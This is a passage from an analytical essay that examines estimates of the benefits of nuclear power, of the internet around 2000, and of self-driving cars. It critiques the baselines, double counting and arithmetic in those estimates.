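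A large coal share is reasonable for the years in question. Utilities ordered most of the world's reactors before 1990, and Kharecha and Hansen point out that efficient gas plants suited to constant running only became available in the early 1990s. American law also barred most new large power stations from burning gas or oil between 1978 and 1987. But 95% is probably too high. Their method leaves out oil, which kills fewer people per TWh than coal and which France was burning in large amounts when it began its main reactor programme. They also held demand fixed, as the Atomic Energy Commission had in its breeder analysis, although more expensive electricity would have reduced demand in some countries.

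The death rate for coal is at least as uncertain as the share. It could be four times higher or lower, which is why *Life-saving case for nuclear*, a report from the industry news service World Nuclear News, could give an upper estimate of more than 7.5 million lives. The matching lower estimate is about 460,000. Kharecha later used lower rates himself. *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (Kharecha and Sato, 2019) used newer pollution data, for 2010, and found 12 deaths per TWh of coal in Japan, 14 in Germany and 8 in the United States. Applying a rate of 14 to the whole period would cut the 1.84 million to about 0.9 million. That total is too low, because coal plants in the 1970s and 1980s had far weaker pollution controls than those of 2010.

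The claim that reactors prevented many more deaths than they caused holds despite these uncertainties. If gas had replaced every reactor and its true death rate was at the bottom of the range, reactors would still have prevented about 41,000 deaths, eight times the 4,900 attributed to them. The claim would fail only if renewables or lower electricity use had replaced almost all of the reactors' output, and in the 2000s wind, solar and other non-hydro renewables supplied just 2% of the world's electricity. The size of the total is much less certain. Anything from several hundred thousand to a few million is defensible, so a figure of 1.84 million is too precise.

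### The published objections

Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”*, argued that nuclear power had less near-term potential than energy efficiency and renewables, that it saved lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of weapons proliferation, that it was unsuitable for bringing modern energy to developing countries, and that the estimates of cancer risk from radiation were flawed. Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* (2013).

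The dispute about cancer matters least to the total. Kharecha and Hansen used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even tiny doses of radiation carry a proportional risk of cancer. Their critics thought they had not, although the paper said so. Kharecha and Hansen thought the model probably exaggerated the harm, since a United Nations committee could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. But even if the critics were right and the true nuclear death rate was ten times higher, nuclear power would have caused 49,000 deaths, and the estimate of 1.84 million deaths avoided would fall by only 2.4%.

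The objection about renewables concerns the baseline, and it applies more to the future than to the past. Kharecha and Hansen had also projected that reactors could prevent between 420,000 and 7.04 million deaths from 2010 to 2050, depending on how many operated and whether they replaced gas or coal. They called these figures upper limits because renewables might replace some or most of the reactors. In reply to the critics, they denied presuming that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels, but maintained that wind and solar could not replace plants that run around the clock, because wind and solar output varies with the weather.

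The critics were right that the estimate of 1.84 million deaths avoided leaves out cost. It subtracts the deaths nuclear power caused, but a full comparison would also account for the lives the same spending could have saved elsewhere. Kharecha and Hansen replied that nuclear and renewable electricity cost about the same over a plant's lifetime. That was reasonable in 2013, but solar and wind have since become much cheaper.

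The two sides also disagreed about how quickly reactors can be built. One of the critics, Mark Jacobson, had counted against nuclear power the emissions from fossil plants that keep running during the 10 to 19 years he thought a reactor takes to plan and build. Kharecha and Hansen called this dubious and pointed to France, where nuclear power's share of electricity rose from 8.5% to over 70% between 1977 and 1987. France's expansion shows that fast construction is possible, but its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, took 17 years from the start of construction to grid connection in 2024.

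A second critic, Rabilloud, published a comment. *Response to Comment by Rabilloud on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* begins by noting that his only listed affiliation was an anti-nuclear group, but that affiliation does not settle whether his arguments were sound.

### What replaced the reactors that closed

When reactors close, researchers can observe some of what Kharecha and Hansen had to assume. In the 1980s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut its reactors over safety concerns, and coal plants replaced the lost power. Edson Severnini, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, found that average birth weight fell by 134 grams, or 5.4%, in the counties with the most added pollution, according to Energy Daily, and a count of deaths would leave out that harm.

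When California's San Onofre plant stopped running in early 2012, by contrast, most of the replacement power came from gas plants within the state, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 9 million tonnes in the first year, according to a study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman summarised in *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025). San Onofre had produced roughly 16 TWh a year. At Kharecha and Hansen's death rates, replacing that output with gas would cause about 45 deaths a year, and replacing it with coal would cause about 460.

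Japan's reactor closures after the Fukushima accident were the largest. Nuclear power supplied 25% of the country's electricity in 2010 and none in 2014. Kharecha and Sato report that between 2011 and 2017 Japan generated 155 TWh more from coal and 633 TWh more from gas than it would have at 2010 levels. Their death rates for Japan imply about 2,300 deaths from this extra generation. But Japan lost roughly 1,800 TWh of nuclear output over those years, so coal and gas replaced less than half of it. Extra solar power, some oil and lower demand covered the rest.

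The estimate of 2,300 deaths assumes that the closures caused all the new solar power and all the energy savings. If some of these would have happened anyway, they would have displaced coal or gas had the reactors kept running, and the closures caused more deaths than the rise in fossil fuel use suggests. Kharecha and Sato also estimated that Japan and Germany could together have avoided 28,000 deaths by cutting coal instead of nuclear. The same calculation for Japan alone gives about 21,000. That figure is the extra deaths from closing reactors rather than coal plants, and it is little help in estimating what Japan would have done if the accident had never happened.

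### Germany

The German government shut eight reactors in 2011, after Fukushima, and the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha tried to estimate the baseline, meaning what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, they used hourly data on power stations and machine learning to predict how each plant would have run. They found that coal plants and net imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. According to Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and a total cost of $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from the pollution. That implies almost $8 million per death, so the total cost depends heavily on the value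 assigned to a life. Loiacono and colleagues give the cost in the version published in 2022 as €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

German reactors were producing about 50 TWh a year less by the mid-2010s than in 2010. At that figure, 1,100 deaths a year is about 22 per TWh of lost nuclear output, not far below the 27 that Kharecha and Hansen assumed for the world. Their coal baseline was therefore roughly right for Germany in the 2010s.

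A newer disagreement is about whether it stayed right. Loiacono and colleagues compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other European countries with nuclear power (about half Czechia and a third the Netherlands) whose emissions had followed Germany's closely before 2011. After the closures, Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than those of the synthetic Germany. The gap narrowed from 2017 and had almost closed by 2021, which they attribute to the growth of German renewables. On this evidence the rise in emissions faded, although Kharecha and Hansen had warned in 2013 that it could become substantial in the longer term because fossil fuel plants last for decades.

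Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of emissions by keeping its reactors. Fossil fuels would then have supplied 26.6% of its electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9%.

The two results can both be correct because they use different baselines. Loiacono and colleagues found that Germany caught up with similar countries. Pineda and colleagues asked how much cleaner Germany would have been with its reactors as well as its new wind and solar farms. The second comparison is the better guide to the harm done by the closures, provided Germany would have built those farms anyway, and it probably would have built many of them. In 2010, when the government still planned to extend the lives of the reactors, it set a target of 80% renewable electricity by 2050.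 The synthetic comparison with similar countries also has weaknesses for this purpose. It covers emissions from cars and heating as well as power stations, leaves out pollution from the foreign plants that supplied Germany's imports, and does not measure deaths.

### From past reactors to future ones

For the United States, researchers at MIT and the University of California, Davis modelled what would happen if every reactor closed. S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023) reports 5,200 extra deaths a year from air pollution, and another 80,000 to 100,000 that could follow from the effects on the climate. With the renewables expected by 2030, the pollution deaths fall to 260 a year. American reactors produce about 800 TWh a year, so the results can go on the same scale as the others:

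| Case | What makes up for the reactors | Deaths per TWh of nuclear power lost |
|---|---|---|
| World, 1971–2009 | 95% coal, 5% gas (assumed) | 27 |
| Germany, 2010s | Mostly coal and imports | about 22 |
| United States, all reactors close | Coal, gas and oil | about 6.5 |
| Japan, 2011–2017 | Gas, some coal, solar, lower demand | about 1.3 |
| United States, with 2030 renewables | Mostly cleaner sources | about 0.3 |

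The rows use different death rates for the same fuel, which explains part of the spread. For example, Japan's figure rises to about 3.5 at Kharecha and Hansen's older rates. The rest comes from differences in which power source would run in place of nuclear. An advocate who multiplies a planned reactor's output by 27 deaths per TWh assumes the reactor will displace coal for its whole life. That could be true for some years in India, which still makes most of its electricity from coal, but not in California.

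A baseline can also get the number of reactors wrong. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* describes a paper in which economists extended the construction trend from before Chernobyl and compared it with what countries built afterwards. They concluded that the accident had led to 389 fewer nuclear plants over 38 years and the loss of 318 million years of life in democracies, or more than 800,000 per plant. If each pollution death shortens a life by about ten years, Kharecha and Hansen's 1.84 million avoided deaths come to about 18 million years, or around 42,000 for each of the 441 reactors they studied. A plant can have several reactors, and more recent research puts the harm from fine particles higher, but those differences would have to explain a nearly twentyfold gap. The trend is also a doubtful baseline, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors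 in the 1970s.

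## The internet around 2000: productivity gains added up sector by sector

A reactor makes one product, so estimating the benefits of nuclear power requires only one guess about what else would have produced the electricity. The internet, however, was changing how firms in almost every industry bought, sold and kept records, so economists who wanted a total around 2000 had to estimate the gain in each industry and add up the results.

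Most estimates of the internet's benefits used labour productivity, the output an economy produces per hour of work. American labour productivity grew by about 2.5% a year for nearly three decades after the Second World War, by 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995, and by about 3% a year after that. Almost nobody had foreseen the slowdown or the speedup. The Federal Reserve and Congress needed growth forecasts, and they wanted to know whether the internet would sustain the faster rate.

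### Eight sectors and their heaviest users

The most careful attempt came from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Robert Litan, an economist there, and Alice Rivlin, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, led a task force of experts on eight sectors. *The Economic Payoff from the Internet Revolution* (Litan and Rivlin, 2001) covers cars, other manufacturing, higher education and training, financial services, government, health care, retailing and trucking, which together made up over 70% of American GDP. The experts studied the firms that used the internet most and estimated what would happen over about five years if the rest of each sector caught up.

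The results varied widely, as Rivlin and Litan (2001), in *The Economy and the Internet*, show:

- Manufacturing: Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School started from Cisco Systems, a maker of networking equipment, which put its own savings at more than 5% of costs. He projected savings of 1–2% for manufacturing as a whole, worth $50 billion to $100 billion.
- Cars: Charles Fine and Daniel Raff expected savings of about 11% of costs, not counting dealers, but thought firms would make most of them only once.
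- Health insurance: moving all claims to the web could save $20 billion a year.
- Retailing: Joseph Bailey expected online sales, then about 1% of the total, to stay below 10% for the foreseeable future, with no significant effect on productivity.

Rivlin and Litan thought the savings across the economy "could easily exceed $200 billion annually", but they also said it was too soon for a serious guess about total productivity. According to Sullivan's Reuters report, *Internet will boost productivity growth*, they estimated in their book *Beyond the Dot.coms* that the internet would add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for five years and save $125 billion to $251 billion. In *The “New Economy”*, a commentary for a Federal Reserve conference, Rivlin called the growth range a guess that they had reached by adding up the sector estimates.

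The dollar range must be the yearly saving once the gains are complete, although Sullivan wrote that the savings would total that much "over the next five years", which sounds like a five-year sum. The American economy was producing about $10 trillion a year, and an extra 0.25% or 0.5% each year for five years would raise that by $125 billion or $250 billion. If the gains arrived evenly, the five-year sum would be three times as large.

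### Scaling up from Cisco

The most important step in McAfee's estimate is lowering the saving from Cisco's 5% to 1–2%. A 5% saving throughout manufacturing would have been worth about $250 billion, as much as the top of the final range for the whole economy.

McAfee had good reasons to make a large cut. Cisco sold the equipment that other firms would need to follow its example, and the savings estimate was its own. It had also outsourced most of its production to suppliers that it managed online, so it had far more transactions to make cheaper than a steelmaker with its own furnaces. But leading firms pay for the failed experiments, and later ones can buy software that already works. The right cut might have been smaller or larger than McAfee's, and one company's experience was not enough to determine it.

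Adding up the sectors also risked double counting. If a saving of 1% is worth $50 billion, total costs must be about $5 trillion, which is close to the total sales of American manufacturers, including the parts they sell to one another. When a parts maker saves money and cuts its prices, the carmaker's costs fall too, and a survey of both firms can count the same saving twice. Cheaper trucking can appear once as a gain for truckers and again as a lower delivery bill for factories. Rivlin mentions no deduction for such overlaps. But the eight sectors left out nearly 30% of the economy, and simply adding them up misses any savings there.

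The estimates all depended on ordinary firms changing how they worked. Rivlin wrote that the technology's lasting impact would depend on how the industries using it changed their operations. She suggested that businesses might already have enough computing power, and that reorganising to use it might be the harder part. She and Litan acknowledged that American business was full of badly planned computer projects, but they relied on competition to make slower firms adapt. If competitive pressure was weak, most of the sector estimates would be too high.

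### Lower margins are a transfer

Rivlin and Litan also corrected an error in other people's totals. The internet lets buyers compare prices, which lowers sellers' profit margins, and some analysts had counted the lower margins as a productivity gain.

Suppose a distributor sells factories a million valves a year at $100 each, and each valve costs it $90 to buy and deliver. If online price lists force the price down to $94, the factories save $6 million a year and the distributor earns $6 million less. Its staff still handle the same number of valves in the same hours, so productivity has not changed and the $6 million is a transfer.

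Suppose the squeeze also pushes the distributor to put its paperwork online, which cuts its cost per valve from $90 to $87. Society gains $3 million, the value of the labour and materials it no longer needs. The factories are still $6 million better off, and the distributor is $3 million worse off. An analyst who adds the factories' $6 million to the distributor's $3 million cost saving gets $9 million, three times the real gain.

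Ignoring margins altogether makes the total slightly too small. If the lower price leads factories to buy another 50,000 valves, each worth about $97 to them on average and costing $87 to supply, society gains a further $500,000.

Rivlin and Litan expected some real gains from competition, because firms with high costs would have to improve or close. But their own survey of the sectors mixed real cost savings with lower profit margins. They expected people who took out mortgages online to benefit from both lower margins and cheaper processing, but only the cheaper processing belongs in a productivity total.

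### What would have happened anyway

Rivlin and Litan accepted that nobody could know how productive firms would have been without the internet. Even if the internet did raise productivity, growth might not speed up, because the new gains could replace those from an older technology whose effects were fading.

The estimate for insurance claims shows how much this can matter. Processing a paper claim cost $10 to $15. An older electronic system on private networks reportedly cut that to $2 to $4, and web-based firms hoped to reach 2 to 4 cents. About 40% of doctors' claims were already electronic. At the midpoints of these ranges, moving every claim to the web would save an average of about $8.70 per claim. But if all the paper claims would have moved to the older system anyway, the web saves only about $3 per claim, and the $20 billion shrinks to about $7 billion. Later estimates of savings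 from AI in health care raise the same problem.

Robert Gordon, a productivity specialist at Northwestern University, argued that the gains from information technology were largely confined to the industry that made it, and he ranked the internet thirteenth among the major innovations of the past century. Other sceptics pointed out that online sales were tiny compared with about $6 trillion of private economic activity. The Economist had also found essentially no link between how heavily an industry invested in information technology and how fast its total factor productivity grew.

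Rivlin and Litan answered that productivity growth normally slows late in a boom, when firms hire less productive workers, but this time it had sped up. The speedup was evidence of a lasting change in the economy, but not evidence that the internet had caused it.

### The bolder totals

Other forecasters were less restrained. According to InternetNews' *E-Commerce To Generate $1.25 Trillion in Savings By 2002*, the research firm Giga Information Group expected e-commerce to save American companies more than $600 billion a year by 2002, up from $15.2 billion in 1998. In 2001 Rivlin and Litan estimated the total volume of e-commerce at $100 billion to $200 billion. Firms can save money online without selling anything there, but savings several times the value of all online trade are implausible.

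Cisco sponsored a survey of more than 2,000 managers in charge of internet projects. Cisco's *Internet Business Solutions Expected to Account for 40 Percent of U.S. Productivity* (2001) gives total savings of $528 billion, of which firms had already made $155 billion, and a contribution of 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The growth figure falls within the Brookings range, but the agreement is weak evidence because Brookings researchers worked on both studies, Cisco was the model firm in one and the sponsor of the other, and the managers were judging their own projects. Cisco also quoted savings of up to $1.4 trillion if every organisation adopted the technology fully, but that figure includes no estimate of actual adoption.

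The best-known number of the period came from Crandall and Jackson (2001), in *The $500 Billion Opportunity*, which the telephone company Verizon funded. They estimated the benefits of broadband, the fast connections that were replacing dial-up. The $500 billion is the present value of only the gain from adopting broadband faster. They put the total benefit at about $400 billion a year once 94% of households had broadband, with $300 billion going to consumers and $100 billion to producers. A Reuters story, published by CIOL as *Broadband could add $500 b to US economy*, instead put the benefit at up to $500 billion "annually". The reporter seems to have added the top of a consumer range to the top of a producer range.

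Crandall and Jackson estimated the consumer benefit in two ways. One used the demand for broadband, which gave $297 billion to $460 billion a year. The other was a list of uses:

| Use | Benefit per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | $74–257 billion | Retail, wholesale and shoppers' time cost 3% or 10% less |
| Entertainment | $77–142 billion | Worth as much as cable and satellite television |
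| Telephone calls | $51 billion | $35 a month per household |
| Care of chronic illness | $40 billion | Costs fall by 10% |
| Commuting | $30 billion | 30% of workers stay home one day in five |
| Total | $272–520 billion | |

They were careful not to count the same benefit twice. They used the list to check the demand estimate rather than adding the two, because what people will pay for broadband already reflects what they do with it. They also counted only a third of the gain from better home computers, because the rest came from using the internet.

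Crandall and Jackson's baselines were weaker. They subtracted nothing for the value households lose by watching video online instead of subscribing to cable. Part of the telephone saving was a transfer from phone companies to callers, because some of what callers stopped paying had been profit. The commuting figure covers all telecommuting, including by people who could manage with dial-up.

The demand estimate depended on one assumption. In 2001 about 8.4 million households paid $40 a month for broadband, and their consumer surplus was about $2 billion a year. Crandall and Jackson drew demand as a straight line and assumed that as broadband spread, the line would move outward without changing its slope. Consumer surplus is the triangle between that line and the price. When the line shifts this way, the triangle grows in both width and height, so the surplus rises with the square of the number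 of subscribers:

$2 billion × (122.2 million ÷ 8.4 million)² ≈ $427 billion

Subscribers increase about 15-fold and the benefit about 210-fold. This implies that the household that values broadband most would pay $622 a month. If that maximum had stayed at the $80 a month implied by the 2001 demand line, the benefit would have been about $29 billion. That is surely too low, because Crandall and Jackson were right to expect broadband to become a necessity like the telephone. But they had no data on how far the maximum would rise.

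Greenstein and McDevitt (2009), in *The Broadband Bonus*, later used actual prices and subscriptions. They criticised Crandall and Jackson for counting all the consumer surplus from broadband, including the part that dial-up would have provided. By 2006 about 47 million households had broadband, and Greenstein and McDevitt put the consumer surplus beyond dial-up at $4.8 billion to $6.7 billion a year. Crandall and Jackson's formula gives $42 billion to $63 billion for the same number of households, about nine times as much. Greenstein and McDevitt's estimate is conservative, since it covers only benefits that households expected when they upgraded and is based on the assumption that services invented because of broadband would have appeared anyway.

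Industry totals kept appearing after the dot-com crash. In *The Impact of Broadband and Related Information and Communications Technologies*, a study supported by the Internet Innovation Alliance, Hassett and Shapiro (2016) found that the broadband and ICT sector produced $1,019 billion of value in 2014, or 5.9% of GDP. They also attributed $843 billion of other industries' output, equivalent to another 4.8% of GDP, to the use of the sector's products. These figures measure the sector's size, which is larger than the gain from broadband because the sector's workers and capital would otherwise have produced something else. Adding the two percentages also risks counting a software firm's sales twice, in its own output and in its customers'.

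### The record to 2015

American productivity growth stayed high until about 2004 and then fell by more than half:

| Average growth per year | Before the boom | Boom | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, Syverson | 1.5% (1974–1994) | 2.8% (1995–2004) | 1.3% (2005–2015) |
| Labour productivity, Byrne and colleagues | 1.5% (1978–1995) | 3.3% (1995–2004) | 1.4% (2004–2014) |
| Total factor productivity, Byrne and colleagues | 0.5% (1978–1995) | 1.8% (1995–2004) | 0.5% (2004–2014) |

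These figures come from Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016) and Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). Unlike labour productivity, total factor productivity accounts for the cost of computers and other capital, and it shows the same rise and fall.

The slowdown does not refute the Brookings forecast. Rivlin had said that many of the gains would happen once and that the task force had spread them over five years. A saving of 2.5% spread this way adds half a point a year to growth for five years and then nothing. If the forecast was right, growth should have dropped by up to half a point when the gains ran out, which is a third or less of the actual fall. We can't confirm the forecast from the record either, because productivity growth swung by far more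 than half a point for reasons economists still dispute.

Byrne and colleagues support the mechanism the task force described. They suggest that by the mid-2000s firms had reorganised their supply chains to reduce stock, waste and staff. Bailey was too pessimistic about retailing, partly because he concentrated on online shops. Information technology substantially raised productivity in retailing and wholesaling before 2004, and Rivlin had expected a gain from better supply management.

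Gordon was right that the boom would not last. His claim that few industries outside computing had benefited fits the evidence less well, because productivity gains through 2004 were spread across much of the economy. The slowdown was also widespread.

### Could hidden benefits fill the gap?

Some economists thought the slowdown was partly an illusion, because people were getting search, maps and social networks free and GDP barely counts them. Syverson calculated how large the hidden benefit would have to be to explain the whole slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, output in 2015 would have been about 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person. Only benefits added since 2004 can count toward that total, because people also enjoyed unmeasured benefits before then.

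He then brought other researchers' estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access up to 2015. Those based on what households paid for broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion a year, less than 5% of the gap.

The largest estimate used a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, who valued the time people spend online as well as the money. They found that access could be worth up to 3% of the sum of a person's income and the value of their free time. Syverson valued 10.8 hours of free time a day at the average after-tax wage, which comes to about $86,300 a year, and added $42,100 of disposable income. Three percent of that total is about $3,850 per person. Broadband had spread from about 12% of people in 2004 to 80% in 2015, so the new benefit was $842 billion, less than a third of the gap. Syverson called his assumptions about free time generous.

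He found other evidence that the slowdown was real. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, and the slowdown was no larger in countries with more broadband.

Byrne and colleagues reached the same conclusion by correcting the official data. Official statistics understate how quickly computers and software improve, but this error mattered more during the boom, when more of the computers sold were made in America. Their corrections for equipment, software and other intangible investment make the slowdown larger, because they add about 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 2004 and only 0.2 afterwards.

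### What the sector sums left out

Hidden benefits therefore cannot explain the slowdown, but they still belong in a tally of what the internet did for people. Byrne and colleagues leave free services out of productivity because they treat them as something people produce for themselves in their own time, like a game of football with their children. They nevertheless cite estimates by Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh that free services brought new benefits averaging $25 billion a year between 2002 and 2011, and say this is equivalent to adding about 0.3 points a year to growth in business output. The Brookings range for all eight sectors was 0.25 to 0.5 points a year.

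The task force left out the value of free online services, which may have been about as large as everything it added up. It did foresee that much of the internet's value would lie outside GDP, and Rivlin listed convenience, fewer medical errors and fewer accidents. But the sector experts studied existing industries, and free services such as Facebook and YouTube, which did not exist yet, did not belong to any of them. Crandall and Jackson explained the difficulty with OnStar, a service for drivers. A forecaster in 1970 might have imagined unlocking a car by radio, but it would have been much harder to predict that an operator would call for help when an airbag inflated, because that required airbags, satellite positioning and mobile phones.

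Crandall and Jackson's total may have been closer to the truth than their method justified. Applied to the 80% of households that had broadband in 2015, their formula gives about $250 billion to $370 billion in 2015 dollars. That is two to three times the highest estimate based on what households pay, but well under half of the $990 billion a year that Syverson's time-based method gives for all internet use.

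The sector sums also left out costs. Labour productivity rises when a firm buys more computers, but the firm still has to pay for them. Crandall and Jackson named only minor harms, such as pollution from installers' trips and from generating electricity. They did not count online fraud or the money firms spend defending their networks.

Researchers who value free services directly face the problem of overlap again. *How should we measure the digital economy?* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2020) begins by asking how much someone would have to pay you to give up Google search for a month. Adding the answers for separate services does not give their combined value. The sum is too small for someone who could switch between two search engines, because they would need little to give up either one but far more to give up both. The sum can also be too large. Someone who uses a phone mainly for maps might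 ask for the same $50 to give up either the phone or the maps, and adding the two answers would count that $50 twice.

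## Self-driving cars: adding crashes, congestion and free time

A self-driving car uses cameras, other sensors and software to do all the driving, at least on some roads or in some conditions. Advocates expect it to prevent crashes, shorten traffic jams, save fuel and let drivers do something else on the way. Forecasters often make this free time a main part of their totals, which run from $189 billion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States. The Brookings economists, by contrast, left most of the value of people's spare time out of their total for the internet.

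The largest estimate came from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which in 2013 forecast yearly gains of $488 billion from fewer crashes, $645 billion from higher productivity and $169 billion from lower fuel use. *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2015) estimated the gains if 10%, 50% or 90% of cars drove themselves. *Public and Private Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* (Montgomery, 2018) assumed that all of them did. Montgomery, an economist, wrote it for Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), a group that campaigns to reduce US dependence on oil.

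| Tally, $ billion a year | Crashes | Time and congestion | Fuel and oil | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 488 | 645 | 169 | none | 1,302 |
| Fagnant and Kockelman, 90% adoption, money cost of crashes only | 110 | 63 | counted with congestion | 16 | 189 |
| Fagnant and Kockelman, 90% adoption, with lives and suffering | 355 | 63 | counted with congestion | 16 | 435 |
| Montgomery, low end | 118 | 140 | 13 | 4 | 275 |
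| Montgomery, high end | 503 | 224 | 58 | 11 | 796 |

The crash column depends mostly on which costs the forecaster counts. The money cost of a crash covers medical bills, lost earnings, repairs, legal fees and delays. Analysts can add a value for lost life and suffering, which more than triples the total. Montgomery uses the money cost at his low end and the full value at his high end. This difference accounts for $385 billion of the $521 billion gap in his range of $275 billion to $796 billion, though readers will probably take the gap for doubt about the technology. With the full value at both ends, the range is $660 billion to $796 billion, and with money costs at both ends, it is $275 billion to $411 billion. Montgomery thinks the full value fits his method better, so $660 billion is the more consistent low end.

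Fagnant and Kockelman's total is smaller partly because they leave out free time. They estimate that at 90% adoption, each self-driving car saves $2,910 a year in money costs, or $6,680 with lives and suffering included. Those figures assume that one self-driving car in ten is shared and makes as many trips as ten private cars. The average self-driving car then replaces 1.9 ordinary ones, so the gain for each ordinary car replaced is about $1,530 or $3,520. Unlike most advocates, they also subtract what the technology costs. If it adds $3,000 to the price of a car that lasts 15 years, the $2,910 a year has a net present value of about $19,130 per car at a 10% discount rate.

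Morgan Stanley's $645 billion for productivity consists of $507 billion for time freed in the car and $138 billion for time no longer lost in jams. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, or about 100 billion hours at the average speed of 30 miles an hour that Fagnant and Kockelman assume. The $507 billion is therefore about $5 per hour of driving, more than double the $2.20 implied by Montgomery's highest estimate. Calling it "productivity" is also misleading, because someone who watches a film during the drive adds nothing to economic output.

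### Montgomery's five terms

Montgomery's total is the easiest to take apart, because he shows most of his working. In billions of dollars a year, the two ends are:

- Low: 69 + 3.9 + 71 + 118 + 13 = 275
- High: 153 + 10.6 + 71 + 503 + 58 = 796

The terms, in that order, are free time for car owners, cheaper shared rides, less congestion, fewer crashes and lower oil use.

Montgomery valued the free time from self-driving cars in two ways. For his low estimate he used a survey by Ricardo Daziano and colleagues, who asked Americans how much extra they would pay for a fully self-driving car. The average was $4,900, but 45% would pay nothing extra and 5% would pay more than $24,000. Applying those answers to the 17.5 million cars and light trucks sold each year gives $98.5 billion. For his high estimate he worked out how much less unpleasant travel is for a passenger than for a driver and priced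 the difference at prevailing wages, which gives $219 billion. He then cut both figures by 30%.

The survey figure should have been larger, since buyers could also count easier parking and not having to drive their children around. Montgomery compares the gap to a similar one in home energy savings, where people buy efficient equipment far more slowly than engineers' calculations suggest they should. He does not settle which figure is right.

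**Shared rides.** Driver pay makes up half to two-thirds of a taxi fare, and Montgomery counts the saving from removing the driver as a benefit whether passengers or companies keep it. That is correct if the drivers find equally productive work. If they don't, part of the saving is a transfer from drivers to passengers.

**Congestion.** Montgomery started from an estimate by the Texas A&M Transportation Institute that jams cost $120 billion a year in time and fuel. He credited self-driving cars with removing 40% of that cost ($48 billion) by fitting more cars on the road, 5% ($6 billion) through better timing at junctions and 14% ($17 billion) by preventing crashes that block lanes. The $48 billion depends on the assumption that 50% more road capacity would end every jam caused by bottlenecks.

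Fagnant and Kockelman were more cautious. Even at 90% adoption, they expected delays to fall by 60% on freeways and only 15% on other roads, where turning traffic and pedestrians cause much of the waiting. That would cut total delay by about a third, compared with Montgomery's 59%, and save $40 billion out of $120 billion rather than $71 billion. Both estimates would shrink if easier travel put more cars on the road.

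Most of the gain from using less oil comes from Montgomery's assumption that shared self-driving cars would be electric. That raises a baseline problem, because people can buy electric cars without self-driving technology. A small part of the gain is also a transfer. When Americans use less oil, the world price falls, and Montgomery describes the cheaper imports as a gain to the United States and a loss to oil exporters.

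The oil term also seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. Montgomery values the cleaner air at $12.11 for each barrel saved and assumes a saving of 2 million barrels a day. That comes to about $8.8 billion a year, but he enters $15 billion. Correcting it lowers the whole term from $13 billion to about $9 billion at the low end, and from $58 billion to about $43 billion at the high end.

Montgomery left trucks out of the total and valued them separately at $92 billion to $298 billion a year. The upper figure is almost entirely the pay of every truck driver in the country, which he puts at $296 billion. However, his inputs (revenue of $696 billion, a 15% margin and labour at 44% of costs) give $260 billion. Fagnant and Kockelman count 1.6 million truck drivers, so $296 billion would mean average pay of $185,000. Their count leaves out many self-employed and delivery drivers, but Montgomery's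 estimate still looks too high.

### The overlaps he removed

Montgomery adjusted for double counting, most clearly between free time and congestion. Not having to drive is worth most in a traffic jam, so that benefit shrinks if self-driving cars also shorten the jams. Montgomery therefore counted the shorter jams in full and reduced the value of free time by 30%.

His 30% cut is probably too large, though, which makes his total too small. He reports that congested driving accounts for 20% of miles but 33% of what self-driving is worth to a buyer, which leaves 67% for the other 80% of miles. If all congestion disappeared, the formerly congested miles would be worth as much per mile as the others, and the total would be 67 ÷ 0.8, or 84%, of its former value. That is a 16% cut, but he removes only 59% of congestion, so about 10% would be enough. His source for the 20% measured hours rather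 than miles. If the figure is a share of hours, quicker trips also leave fewer hours to free, and the right cut is perhaps 15%. Using 15% instead of 30% would add $15 billion to the low end of his total and $33 billion to the high end.

He also noticed that the government's estimate of crash costs includes the delays that crashes cause, so he moved $17 billion of those delays from the crash term to the congestion term to avoid counting them twice.

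He identified two other overlaps but did not remove them. One is that people who would pay more for a self-driving car may be paying partly for their own safety, which the crash term also counts. This affects only the low end, because the wage-based estimate at the high end covers only time. The double count must be smaller than the $69 billion that buyers would pay for everything the car offers.

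The other concerns private and shared cars. Montgomery wrote that he would avoid double counting by taking a weighted average of the two, but his total simply adds them. At the high end, he assumes that every buyer owns a self-driving car and that shared cars cover about two-thirds of all miles. His weighted average would have lowered the high end by about $106 billion. That deduction would have been too large, because someone who gives up driving to ride in a shared car also gains free time. The right deduction lies somewhere between zero and $106 billion, and he gives too little detail to narrow it down.

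### One crash, three causes

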